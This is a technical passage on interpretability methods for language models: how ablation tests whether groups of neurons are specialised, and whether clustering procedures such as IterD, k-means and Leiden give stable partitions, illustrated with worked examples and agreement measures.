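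The result of mean ablation depends on which texts are used to compute the mean. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on all arithmetic prompts and 0 on everything else. If the mean is taken over arithmetic prompts, the replacement is also 8, so the neuron looks useless for arithmetic even if the model relies on it. If the mean is taken over mixed text, a tenth of it arithmetic, the replacement is 0.8, and ablation will hurt arithmetic if the model relies on the neuron.

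Resampling uses only values the neuron really produces, but these can conflict with the rest of the input. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced the activations of a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 50% when they used mean activations and 48% when they used zeros, but to between 18% and 27% when they used activations from random or machine-generated text. Each method replaced the same units, so the further drop of at least 20 points must come from the resampled activations themselves. Activations from a similar sentence would presumably do less harm than activations from random characters.

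No ablation method always does the least damage. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting neurons to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean activation. The same could hold for language models with ReLU, because most of their activations are already zero, and using the mean would make usually inactive neurons slightly active on every token.

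Replacing neurons' activations with zeros rather than means often affects the size of the accuracy drop more than the comparison between groups. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used both methods to remove groups of neurons from five models. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.80 to 0.98.

### Removing every module and measuring every function

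A drop in coding accuracy after the removal of a "coding" module shows that the model needed those neurons, but it might have needed them for everything. To find out, one has to remove each module in turn and measure every function each time. Here are some invented results, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Module removed | Arithmetic | Coding | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arithmetic" | 30 | 3 | 2 |
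| "Coding" | 28 | 31 | 33 |
| "Grammar" | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose that removing a random group of neurons lowers the score on any task by about 3 points. The arithmetic module is then specific, because removing it harms arithmetic and hardly anything else. Removing the coding module harms every task, but if each module were tested only on its own function, the coding module would rank slightly above the arithmetic module (a drop of 31 points against 30). Removing the grammar module has no more effect than removing a random group, no matter how active the module is on grammatical sentences.

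Whether a module looks specific can depend on whether one compares down the columns or along the rows. Li and Subramani's "specificity gap" compares down the column. It is the drop on a task when its own group is removed, minus the average drop on that task when the other groups are removed. For coding this gives 31 − (3 + 4)/2 = 27.5, which makes the coding module look specific. Comparing along the row instead subtracts the average drop on the other tasks when the coding group is removed, which gives 31 − (28 + 33)/2 = 0.5. Averaging over all the modules hides this difference, because the average gap is the same in both directions (9.3 here), so a study should report each module separately.

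Drops in accuracy also need a common scale. On a test with four options, where chance is 25%, a model that scores 40% can lose only about 15 points before it is guessing, while one that scores 95% can lose 70. Dividing each drop by the gap between the original score and chance makes the drops comparable, and so does measuring the log probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

The random groups should have as many neurons in each layer as the module does. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) provides an example. Disabling 5,228 neurons selected for grammar, about 1.1% of the model's total, changed the part of speech of the next word 41.2% of the time. Disabling equally many random neurons in each layer changed it 3.6% of the time. Li and Subramani build the comparison into their measure of necessity:

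$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without a random group} - \text{accuracy without the module}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% intact, 76% after a random group of neurons is removed, and 40% after the module is removed instead. The module's necessity is then (76 − 40)/80, or 0.45.

Comparing a module with one random group of neurons isn't enough, because removing some random groups does unusual damage. If removing the module does more damage than removing any of $R$ random groups, the probability of that happening by chance is $1/(R+1)$. The lowest probability the test can give is therefore 0.25 with three random groups, 0.05 with 19, and 0.01 with 99.

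Finally, the test prompts must differ from those used to choose the neurons. Among several hundred thousand neurons, some will look important on any set of prompts by chance. Li and Subramani chose neurons on 1,000 examples of each task and measured accuracy on 200 others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also checked whether separate sets of sentences led to the same units. Two random selections of 1% of units should share only 0.01% of all units. Removing the selected units lowered grammatical performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. However, the grammatical phenomena with the most consistent units didn't show significantly larger effects, so checking for consistency doesn't replace testing what happens when the units are removed.

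### Testing a partition known only from activity

The only evidence for Yu and colleagues' ten modules in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 comes from activity, so the modules are a good candidate for this design. The table would have a row for each module and a column for each of the seven prompt categories, and the 1,400 test prompts that Yu and colleagues set aside could serve as new inputs. Before any runs, the experimenter would predict in writing, from each module's name, which column it should affect most. With 20 random groups per module, there would be 210 groups to remove, including the modules themselves. Testing each removal on every prompt would take 294,000 runs, which is manageable for such a small model.

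Each module holds about a tenth of the model's neurons, so removing any of them might produce results similar to removing the coding module. To avoid this, one could remove a random 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of each module's neurons, then compare the modules at a percentage where removing random groups of neurons still does little damage. The mean activations that replace those of the removed neurons should be computed from all seven categories in equal parts, because a mean over coding prompts would preserve what those prompts have in common.

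It would also help to compute the same table for modules from k-means. If those modules were equally specific, the more elaborate objective would have no functional advantage. Another test could compare the neurons that clearly prefer their module with those that the balance term may have placed there. If only the first group affects the module's category, the module has a real core but an arbitrary boundary.

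The experiments on other groupings provide only parts of such a table. Those that added noise to T5's experts tested only language tasks, and the parcel interventions didn't remove anything. Masking functional networks in Qwen2.5-3B ruined performance on nearly every task, much like removing the invented coding module.

### Three tests for a small community

Shilov and colleagues use a different design for their communities in Llama-3.1-8B. They test each community on single prompts, and ask both whether the prediction changes without it and whether it survives with little else. They measure the change with the KL divergence, which compares the original probabilities $p$ of all possible next tokens with the probabilities $q$ after the intervention:

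$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to 50%. For a prompt $x$, a community $C$ and a set of layers $S$, the three tests are:

$$\mathrm{Nec} = D_{KL}\big(p_x \,\|\, p_x^{-C_S}\big) \ge 0.7$$

$$\mathrm{LayerNec} = D_{KL}\big(p_x \,\|\, p_x^{-S}\big) \ge 0.7$$

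$$\mathrm{Suff} = D_{KL}\big(p_x \,\|\, p_x^{C|S}\big) \le 0.2$$

A community passes the necessity test if setting its neurons in those layers to zero changes the prediction a lot. The layers pass the layer necessity test if zeroing all their feed-forward neurons except the "always on" ones changes the prediction a lot. The community passes the sufficiency test if the prediction stays nearly the same when only its neurons and the "always on" ones are kept in those layers and the other feed-forward neurons there are zeroed.

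Without layer necessity, the sufficiency test would be too easy, because on some prompts the model barely uses the feed-forward neurons in a given layer, and keeping any group of them, or none, preserves the prediction. When a community passes both tests, removing all of the layer's feed-forward neurons loses the prediction, and restoring the community's few neurons brings it back.

"Sufficient" here means only that the community can replace the other feed-forward neurons in its own layers, not that it could produce the prediction alone. The attention parts and all the layers outside $S$ keep working, and the intervention affects only the last token of the prompt.

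Zeroing tens of thousands of neurons may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to their function. Such a disturbance makes the layer necessity test easier to pass and the sufficiency test harder, since sufficiency requires the prediction to survive it.

Shilov and colleagues also test each community several times on each prompt, once for every run of consecutive entries in the list of layers that contain its neurons. A community in 15 layers gets 120 attempts. More attempts produce more accidental passes, so the shuffled groups get the same number of attempts.

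### Six neurons after "an"

The clearest case is the six-neuron community for words beginning with a vowel, which has one neuron in each of six layers between layers 2 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Removing the six neurons changes the top prediction to "crucial".

To avoid testing only on favourable prompts, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them:

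| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing the six neurons takes away most of the top token's original average probability of 0.57, while removing six random neurons hardly changes most predictions. Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers are enough to keep the prediction almost intact.

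Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers. Some of the other neurons may favor words beginning with consonants, an effect the six normally outweigh. Removing both groups would then do less damage than removing only the six.

The community is also quite specific, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole group passed the tests ended in "an". The researchers tested a community only on prompts where at least one member had a high attribution score, so the results don't cover its removal on every prompt. Still, a group whose removal harmed the model on every prompt would have passed on many other prompts too.

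They then took 100 prompts on which the community passes, removed the other feed-forward neurons in the six layers as before, and tried all 64 combinations of the six members. These are the most telling results:

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
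| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing because the other neurons compensate. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six matters and missed the group. The attribution search probably found them because it ranks neurons only against others in the same layer, so a neuron with a small estimated effect can still be among the top five.

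Other communities have much less redundancy. In the one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. One therefore can't assume that the neurons in a community are redundant. Testing every combination of neurons is possible only for small communities, since even the 42 neurons in the multiplication community have about 4.4 trillion combinations.

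### How many predictions the communities explain

At least one community passes all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts if a single layer is enough. The share falls to 8.7% if one community must pass for at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for twelve layers.

Shuffled groups pass the one-layer test on about 3% of prompts, probably because a single strong neuron can sometimes account for a layer's contribution, so any group containing it passes. Up to 30% of the one-layer successes may therefore be weak evidence of which neurons belong together. The researchers report no shuffled figure for twelve layers, where accidental passes should be much rarer, so the 3.3% pass rate there is more impressive than its closeness to the one-layer baseline suggests.

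### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues come closest to producing the full table of removals. They used 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

Each task's set contained the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Neurons shared by two tasks made up 12.9% of the tasks' combined sets when both tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains.

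They then removed each task's neurons and measured accuracy on every other task, which makes 2,070 combinations. They left out the effect of a task's neurons on the task itself, since that would be large almost by construction. The average drops, 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them, hide large differences between the domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Own neurons removed: drop on own domain | Own neurons removed: drop on other domains | Other domains' neurons removed: drop on own domain |
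|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

(Drops are in percentage points.)

Language is the most distinct domain by a wide margin. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy drops wasn't statistically significant in either direction. The overall averages are weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. Many of its tasks are closely related, such as adding two numbers and adding three. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within domains would be about 19 points instead of 25.9, still far above the drop across domains.

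The size of the drops also depends on the ablation method. The main experiment used counterfactual ablation, which steers the model towards a wrong answer, as in the example of "is" and "are". In Qwen2.5-32B, the average drop within a domain, weighting the four domains equally, was about 18 points with this method, 5 when activations were replaced with zeros and 4.5 when they were replaced with means. The drop on other domains also shrank, from about 2 points to 0.6, so the neurons are about as specific to their domains as the main result suggests, but the model depends on them less than that result suggests.

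Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how many neurons they share, using four clusters, a number chosen in advance. The clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.78. This shows that tasks from one domain tend to use similar sets of neurons, but it doesn't divide the model's neurons into four modules.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could produce such clusters without any shared reasoning. Clustering the prompts by sentence meaning gave an ARI of 0.39, and clustering them by vocabulary gave 0.12. Meaning therefore accounts for part of the pattern but apparently not all of it.

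As another control, the researchers ran the analysis on the small version of GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning ones. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, but the language tasks accounted for most of this. Without them the ratio was 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance. The prompts alone evidently don't produce the full pattern in every model. However, the smallest of the six models has about two hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so GPT-2's size could explain the difference just as well as its lack of ability could. An early training checkpoint of one of the six models would be a closer control.

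### Looking for a language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted a procedure neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units whose activations differed most between the two. The units were the outputs of whole transformer layers rather than feed-forward neurons.

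In ten models, they set the top 1% of these units to zero. The intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". With random units removed, the five models in the published example still gave that ending or a similar one, but with the language units removed they produced gibberish. Even when only 0.125% of units were removed, removing language units lowered scores on three language benchmarks much more than removing random units did.

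Hanna and colleagues offer another explanation. Some units in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that selects units by large differences in activation will tend to pick these outliers, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. The random units probably included few outliers, so a better control would have used random units whose typical activations matched those of the selected units.

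The experiment also can't separate language from other abilities because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language units can't understand any task given as text. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting neurons that affect particular grammatical choices. Removing those neurons barely harmed reasoning.

The same procedure gave mixed results for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic. They looked for units involved in theory of mind (working out what other people believe) by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for theory of mind.

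A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters and reported more discouraging results. Removing the selected units did no significantly greater damage than removing random ones. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the units selected for mathematics also harmed theory of mind performance more than removing the units selected for theory of mind did.

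This is compatible with the results of Han and colleagues, whose attribution scores take the effect on the answer into account. Comparing activations identified units that respond to hard arithmetic or to false beliefs, but the models apparently didn't depend on those units in particular. The small number of examples (ten stories of each kind for theory of mind) probably contributed too.

### Separate modules or graded specialisation

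These results could mean either that the model contains separate modules or that its neurons are specialised to varying degrees, with every function using some neurons that other functions also use.

The evidence for separate modules comes mainly from removing neurons. In Han and colleagues' experiment, removing neurons for language tasks affected other language tasks about 44 times as much as it affected reasoning, and all six models showed the same general pattern. Li and Subramani found something similar with six tasks and smaller models. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons. When they removed whole attention heads and feed-forward layers instead, the difference was 1 to 5 points, so earlier studies of these larger components could easily have missed the specialisation.

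The overlaps fit graded specialisation better. Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons should overlap by about 0.05%. The 3.0% overlap between domains is small compared with the 12.9% overlap within them, but it is about 60 times the chance level, so the domains are not disjoint. Tasks in the same domain aren't very close either, since a 12.9% overlap means that two tasks share only about 23% of their neurons.

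The contrast also fades as the sets grow:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

If each domain had its own module containing 5% of the neurons, tasks from different domains would share no neurons in any of these rows. The neurons added in the lower rows have weaker scores, so some of them are probably noise. But noise would pull the overlap across domains towards 2.6%, and the measured overlap is 10.2%. The effects of removal also become less specific to a domain as more neurons are removed. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 0.05% of neurons lowered performance by 15 points within domains and about 1 point across them, while removing 5% lowered it by 43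 and 17 points.

The shared neurons could be general-purpose ones, like the "always on" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and the modules might look separate without them. This is easy to check by excluding every neuron selected for most of the 46 tasks and measuring the overlaps again. If the overlap across domains fell close to chance, the case for separate modules would be much stronger.

A task may also not have a fixed set of neurons. Li and Subramani selected the most influential 10% of neurons on each example, then grouped the neurons selected on at least half of a task's examples. This group was specific to its task, but it covered only about 4% of the neurons selected on a typical example. Most of the selected neurons changed from one example to the next.

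Circuits that overlap little can evidently still do similar work, much as different pairs of neurons can preserve the model's prediction after "an". Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models, where each circuit was a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. Pairs of circuits for grammar-like tasks shared a median of 15% of their connections, only slightly more than the 11% shared when one task was grammar-like and the other involved reasoning or knowledge. But when the researchers kept one task's circuit and replaced everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt, circuits for grammar-like tasks did better on each other's tasks than on the other tasks.

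On balance, graded specialisation seems the better description, with small sets of strongly specialised neurons inside a larger network that the domains share. The tasks may make the domains look more separate than they are, because each task belongs to one domain and few resemble ordinary requests that mix several, such as a word problem about people's intentions. Coverage is a bigger problem for partitioning the whole model. Each of the 46 tasks selects 0.1% of the model's neurons, so together they select at most 4.6% and leave at least 95% unassigned.

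## Whether the algorithm stops, and whether repeated runs agree

Ablation can test a module that a procedure has already found, but it can't show whether the same procedure would find that module again if rerun on the same data. A group called "mathematics" might pass every ablation test and still be missing from the next run, in which case nobody could say that the model divides into that module and nine others. One can prove that Yu and colleagues' algorithm, IterD, stops, but the proof guarantees little else.

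### Why IterD stops

IterD moves one neuron or text sample at a time to the module that gives the highest score $L$, which combines activation inside the modules with balance between their sizes. Staying put is always one of the options, so no step can lower $L$. Yu and colleagues write that the search increases the objective monotonically. But a score that never falls could also stay level forever while neurons keep moving, so a proof needs two more facts:

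1. The number of partitions is finite. With $N$ neurons, $M$ samples and $K$ modules, there are at most $K^{N+M}$.
2. No partition comes back. If a neuron moves only when this raises $L$, every new partition scores higher than all the earlier ones, so the search can't return to any of them.

A search that never repeats a partition must eventually reach one where no move raises $L$. The next full round changes nothing, so IterD stops.

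The second fact depends on how the algorithm handles ties. If a neuron fits two modules equally well, a rule that prefers a change would move it back and forth forever while $L$ stayed the same. Leaving tied neurons where they are avoids this. Choosing the lowest-numbered of the tied modules also works, because each tied move then lowers the sum of the neurons' module numbers, which can't go on indefinitely. Yu and colleagues give no rule for ties. Exact ties should be rare in real activations, but rounding errors can make a move and its reverse both look like tiny improvements, so it is safer to move a neuron only when $L$ rises by some minimum amount.

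The proof also depends on IterD moving each neuron before evaluating the next. If it chose the best moves for all neurons first and then made them together, many neurons that fit both modules about equally well could move to the smaller module at once, make it the larger one, and move back in the next round.

The proof shows only that the search ends at a fixed point, a partition that no single move improves. This partition may not be the best one, and a different start may lead to another. The proof also gives no useful bound on the running time, because the number of possible partitions is so large.

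### A table with two right answers

Take four invented neurons and four samples. Each has two attributes: code or prose, and English or Chinese. A neuron's activation on a sample is 1 if both attributes match, 0 if one does and −1 if neither does:

| Neuron | English code | Chinese code | English prose | Chinese prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English code | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Chinese code | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
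| English prose | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese prose | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(Full standardisation would multiply every value by 1.41, which changes every score by the same factor.)

Suppose one module has the code neurons and code samples, and the other has the prose neurons and prose samples. The activations inside the two blocks add up to 4 over 8 cells, so their average is 0.5. Each block has 4 cells, so the balance term is 4 and $L = 0.5 \times 4 = 2$. Moving any one neuron or sample to the other module lowers the average to 0.25 and the balance term to 3, so $L$ falls to 0.75, which makes the partition a fixed point.

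Splitting by language gives the same numbers, so it is also a fixed point. No division of this table into two modules scores above 2, so even an algorithm that always found a best partition could return either split. Both describe something real about the neurons.

The order of the steps can determine which split IterD finds. Suppose the neurons start out split between code and prose, and the samples start out split by language. IterD updates the neurons first, so it regroups them to match the samples and ends with the language split. A version that updated the samples first would end with the split between code and prose.

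Some fixed points score poorly. If the first module starts with only the English-code neuron and the English-code sample, IterD moves the Chinese-code and English-prose neurons into it and then stops with $L = 1$, half the best score. IterD can also stop at a weak pattern. Suppose the difference between code and prose counts for 0.9 of the activation and language for 0.1, so that a match on code or prose alone gives 0.8 and a match on language alone gives −0.8. The code and prose split now scores 3.6 and the language split 0.4, but the language split is still a fixed point.

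When two runs disagree, their scores are the first thing to check. A much lower score for one run suggests that its search got stuck. If the scores are nearly equal, the runs may have found different patterns in the same neurons.

### Measuring agreement

The numbering of modules is arbitrary, so module 3 in one run may correspond to module 7 in another. The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which Hubert and Arabie published in 1985, avoids this problem by looking at pairs of neurons. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of neurons that are in module $i$ in one run and module $j$ in the other, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the sizes of those modules. Random partitions with the same module sizes would put

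$$E = \frac{\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

pairs together in both runs on average. The ARI compares the actual number with this:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E}$$

Suppose that one run divides 12 neurons into three groups of four, and that in the next run one neuron from the first group swaps places with one from the second. Ten of the 12 neurons, or 83%, keep their group. Each run puts 18 of the 66 possible pairs of neurons in the same group, and 12 of those pairs are grouped together in both runs. Chance alone would give an expected 18 × 18 / 66, or 4.9, shared pairs, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is (12 − 4.9)/(18 − 4.9) = 0.54. The ARI is lower than 83% partly because it counts a pair as shared only if both runs put its two neurons in the same group.

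Variation of information, which uses entropy $H$ and mutual information $I$, measures distance instead of agreement:

$$\mathrm{VI}(C,C') = H(C,C') - I(C;C')$$

This is the information needed to work out each partition from the other. It is 0 for identical partitions and can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits.

Matched Jaccard overlap pairs each module with one from the other run and averages the share of neurons they have in common:

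$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|C_k \cap C'_{m(k)}|}{|C_k \cup C'_{m(k)}|}$$

Here $m$ is the one-to-one matching that gives the highest average. The measures look quite different on the two small examples:

| Comparison | Neurons that keep their group | ARI | VI (bits) | Matched Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 neurons, two swapped | 83% | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| 4 neurons, code and prose against language | 50% | −0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |

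An ARI of −0.5 means less agreement than chance, but it is negative only because there are so few neurons. With a thousand neurons of each kind, the ARI between the two splits would be almost 0. The Jaccard score has no correction for chance, so its 0.33 has to be compared with the score for unrelated partitions, which is also about 0.33 for two equal halves but only about 0.05 for ten equal modules.

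For ten large modules of equal size, the ARI corresponds roughly to these shares of neurons, if those that move spread evenly over the other modules:

| Neurons that keep their module | ARI |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0 |

The ARI is less suitable when communities differ greatly in size. A community of 128 neurons contains 8,128 pairs and one of six contains 15, so the large communities almost completely determine the result. For small communities, reporting each one's Jaccard overlap is better. If a rerun replaces one neuron in a community of six, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

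The ARI can also compare a grouping with known labels. Han and colleagues used it to compare task clusters against four domains chosen in advance, so their ARI of 0.78 doesn't measure stability.

### Where the randomness comes from

K-means starts from randomly chosen centres, so repeated runs can disagree. Suppose four neurons have records at the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1), and k-means must split them into two clusters. The natural split separates the two points on the left from the two on the right, with a total squared distance of 1. But if both starting centres are on the left, the algorithm groups the two lower points together and the two upper points together. The new centres are (2, 0) and (2, 1). Every point is already nearest to its own cluster's centre, so the algorithm stops with a total of 16. Two of the six possible pairs of starting points give this worse result.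 IterD inherits this randomness if it starts from a k-means partition.

Leiden's randomness comes from its visiting order and its random merges. In the earlier example of neurons A, B and C, a resolution $\gamma$ of 256 kept C out of the group {A, B}. But the edges A–B and B–C were equally strong, so the visiting order determines which of A and C is left out. If Leiden visits A first, A joins B and C is left alone, but if it visits C first, C joins B instead, and the score is 44 either way.

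Researchers often fix the random seed so that others can reproduce their result exactly. This makes the program repeat the same random choices, so it doesn't show what would have happened with different ones.

Agreement tends to fall as the number of clusters rises, because there are more ways to split one natural group while merging two others. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) found this in five k-means runs on GPT-2's token embeddings (the vectors that represent words and word pieces), although the ARI stayed far above zero. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) grouped neurons from the visual cortex of mice with a Gaussian mixture, a method similar to k-means that lets a neuron belong partly to several clusters. On the same data, the results became extremely sensitive to the random seed as the number of clusters increased from 5 to 60.

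Methods that group learned features have an additional source of randomness, because retraining the dictionary can give different features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a dictionary of 15 features with five different seeds, and on average 93.3% of the features had a close match in another run. The paper cites about 30% for large dictionaries. Retraining the dictionary could therefore considerably change parcels built from hundreds of thousands of features, even if the clustering step were repeatable.

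### Many partitions with almost the same score

Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) showed in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that a huge number of partitions typically score nearly as well as the best one on modularity, the usual objective for finding communities. A better search therefore wouldn't remove all the disagreement between runs.

Good and colleagues consider a network of $k$ equal groups with few links between them. Merging two groups lowers modularity by at most $2/k^2$. With 20 groups, that is 0.005 out of a maximum of about 0.95. There are about 175 million ways to merge five separate pairs of the 20 groups, and none lowers modularity by more than 0.025. Good and colleagues put the total number of alternative partitions between $2^{k-1}$ and the $k$th Bell number, which counts all the ways to group $k$ items. For 20 groups, these are about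 524,000 and 52 trillion. Both totals include some poor partitions, such as the one that merges everything, which has a modularity of 0. Still, as a network becomes more modular, each merge lowers modularity by less and the number of possible merges grows, so the best partition is hardest to single out in networks with the most groups.

In a bacterium's metabolic network with 482 nodes, Good and colleagues found that nearly all the disagreement between high-scoring partitions was about the largest groups, which researchers would be most likely to interpret. They collected many of these partitions, kept the nine largest groups in each and merged all the rest. The average distance between the partitions, measured by variation of information, fell by only 0.05%.

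They expect other objectives to behave similarly. The constant Potts model, which Shilov and colleagues use, avoids modularity's bias against small communities, but merging or splitting one of several thousand communities still changes the total score only slightly. IterD's objective must have many near-ties too. If 1,000 neurons fit two modules almost equally well, there are $2^{1000}$ ways to place them with nearly the same $L$. But those partitions would agree on the other 249,880 neurons, so the number of near-ties matters much less than how much the partitions differ.

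### Stable answers can be wrong

Repeatability can be a misleading guide to whether modules are real and how many there are. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed why in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006). They consider an algorithm that finds the best clustering of any sample, and prove that two large random samples from the same source will give the same clusters if the source has a single best clustering, but not if symmetry makes several different clusterings equally good. Neither result depends on the number of real clusters.

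In their example, points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and between 12 and 16, forming two clear clusters. If k-means has to find three, it must split one of the intervals. Both choices are equally good, so the result varies from sample to sample, which correctly indicates that three is the wrong number. But if the right-hand interval holds slightly more of the points, splitting it is always better, and three clusters are perfectly stable even though three is still wrong. Points spread evenly over a single interval have no clusters, yet k-means is stable on them for any number of clusters.

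Ben-David, Pál and Simon showed in *Stability of k-Means Clustering* that the stability of k-means is determined entirely by the number of optimal solutions. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that a clustering is stable if few points lie near the boundaries between clusters, but that a stable clustering can also have many points near its boundaries. Stability therefore isn't evidence of a natural gap between clusters.

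These results concern new samples of data and a perfect search, whereas restarts keep the data fixed and test an imperfect search. Restarts can disagree even when a perfect search would always return the same partition. For example, the table in which language counts for only 0.1 has a single best partition, but IterD can still stop at the language split. Restarts would reveal that problem, but not that a stable partition had cut a continuous range of neurons into arbitrary pieces.

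### Combining the runs

One response to disagreement is to keep the run with the highest score. Another is to combine the runs, as Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, propose. They start from a co-assignment matrix $D$, whose entry $D_{ij}$ is the share of runs that put nodes $i$ and $j$ in the same group. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the clustering algorithm many times.
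2. Calculate $D$.
3. Set every entry below a threshold to zero.
4. Treat $D$ as a new graph and run the same algorithm on it the same number of times.
5. Stop if all the new partitions are identical. Otherwise calculate a new $D$ from them and continue from step 3.

On artificial networks with known communities, the consensus of 150 runs was closer to the truth than a typical single run for all four algorithms plotted. On a roundworm's neural network, with 453 nodes, consensus partitions from different sets of runs agreed more closely than the best single partitions from those sets for five of six algorithms. About 50 runs were enough on the artificial networks. The best threshold depended on the algorithm, and was low for Louvain and fairly high for an older greedy method.

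The five invented neurons that did sums and dates show what the matrix can add. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 helped with sums, and neurons 3, 4 and 5 with dates, so a partition had to put neuron 3 on one side. Suppose half the runs give {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and the other half give {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
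| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are always in the same group, as are 4 and 5, while neuron 3 is sometimes with one pair and sometimes with the other. The matrix therefore recovers some of the overlap that each partition hides. Lancichinetti and Fortunato's procedure would lose this overlap again, because when a node is left without edges, it reconnects that node to its strongest neighbours so that every node ends up in a group. For neurons, leaving such a node unassigned seems better.

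Consensus can also hide a real disagreement between runs. If half the runs split the four neurons of the earlier table by language and half split them by code versus prose, neurons that share either attribute have a co-assignment of 0.5. A threshold above 0.5 leaves no groups. With a lower threshold, a small accidental majority for either split could decide the result and erase the other split.

Independent component analysis (ICA) needs a different version of the check, because it gives every unit a weight in every component instead of a single label. Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *ICASSO*, run ICA many times, pool all the components, and cluster them by the absolute correlation $|r_{ij}|$ between their signals. A component that returns in every run forms a tight cluster. They measure this with the average similarity inside cluster $C_m$ minus the average similarity to the components outside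 it:

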